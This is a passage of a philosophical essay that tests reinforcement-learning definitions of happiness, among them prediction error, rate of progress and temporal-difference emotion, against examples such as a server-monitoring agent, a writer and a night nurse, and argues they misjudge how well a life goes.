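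Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness does not favour improvement either. An agent gets no happiness from an improvement it fully expects, and even rising rewards can make it unhappy. In one of their examples, Alice joins a trial without knowing whether she is receiving a placebo or a drug that gives more pleasure with each dose but harms people in the long run. The pleasure is evidence that she is getting the drug, so her expectations fall and she is unhappy.

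An agent can be happy because of luck or because it expected too little. Suppose the server agent's estimates were permanently fixed at −10. A healthy minute would give it a happiness of 1 − 9 + 10 = 2, and a minute of outage 0 − 9 + 10 = 1, so it would be happy whatever happened. Daswani and Leike point out that this agent would not act sensibly. In another of their examples, a pessimistic agent never accepts a loss of 1 point to enter a state that would then give it 2 points at every step, so it misses the happiness that a more optimistic agent gets while still learning how good that state is.

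Daswani and Leike also compared their definition with data from 18,420 people who had played a gambling game on their phones and repeatedly rated their happiness. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model based on accumulated reward. They call the result inconclusive. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so prediction error and reward were hard to distinguish.

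The definition fits the finding that people often return to roughly their usual level of happiness after a major gain or loss. On this account, they learn to expect their new circumstances. But it does not explain why some people are usually happier than others.

### Feelings about the rate of progress

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed a related theory of human feeling in 1990. They argued that people compare how fast they are approaching a goal with how fast they think they should be. People feel good when they are ahead of that standard and bad when they are behind it, however close the goal is.

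Suppose a writer has 100 pages to write and thinks she should finish 10 a day. She feels good if she writes 12 and bad if she writes 8, although both bring her closer to finishing. On Carver and Scheier's theory, she would feel bad about writing 8 even if she had predicted it correctly and her prediction error were zero, because 8 is below her standard. Their theory also predicts that people who are ahead will ease off.

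On this theory, a caretaker's feelings depend on the standard she applies. A night nurse whose patients are all stable makes no progress towards a goal. She will be frustrated if she expects some visible improvement every hour, but she has nothing to feel bad about if she thinks the job doesn't call for progress.

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, treats joy and distress as prediction errors, and hope and fear as the errors people experience when they imagine what may happen. He describes his wife's fear as she held their six-year-old son at the edge of a ravine. She could imagine him falling, whereas the boy felt no fear. Once someone has fully adjusted to a future change, imagining it produces no further error and so no fear.

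Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan (2022) asked why people get used to good things and compare themselves with others. They simulated agents whose reward depended partly on how outcomes compared with their earlier expectations and with a standard they aspired to. In many environments, these agents learned faster and performed better than agents rewarded only for the task, but they were less happy by the researchers' measure. Comparison encouraged them to explore, but it became harmful when it went unchecked or when there were too many similar options.

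These simulations suggest that dissatisfaction can be useful to a learner even when its situation is good. If so, dissatisfaction is a poor guide to how good the situation is. Broekens also limits his theory to reactions to events. It does not count moods, pain or absorption in a demanding activity as emotions, so it leaves out much of what makes a quiet life pleasant or a painful one bad.

A hedonist could still argue that only people's feelings matter, and that a good they no longer notice adds nothing to their lives. This is a serious reply, because people with steady good health often give it no thought. But it also assumes that the relevant feeling consists entirely of prediction error or of progress measured against a standard, whereas someone in constant pain may come to expect every minute of it and still suffer.

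Adding up happiness over a lifetime reveals another problem. If the agent's estimates never change, the later estimates cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping:

discounted sum of happiness = return − V(s₀)

The total therefore depends both on how good the agent's life is and on how little it expected at the start. With γ at 0.9, an agent that always has a healthy server receives a return of 10. If it expects 10 from the start, its total happiness is 0. If it expects 0 and never updates that estimate, the total is 10. If it starts at 0 and moves its estimate by half of each error, the total is about 6.9.

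All three agents have the same healthy server for the same length of time. If this total measured how well a life went, people could benefit a child by teaching it to expect misery and then giving it an ordinary life. The child might well be pleasantly surprised for years, but that would be a bad reason to teach it to expect misery.
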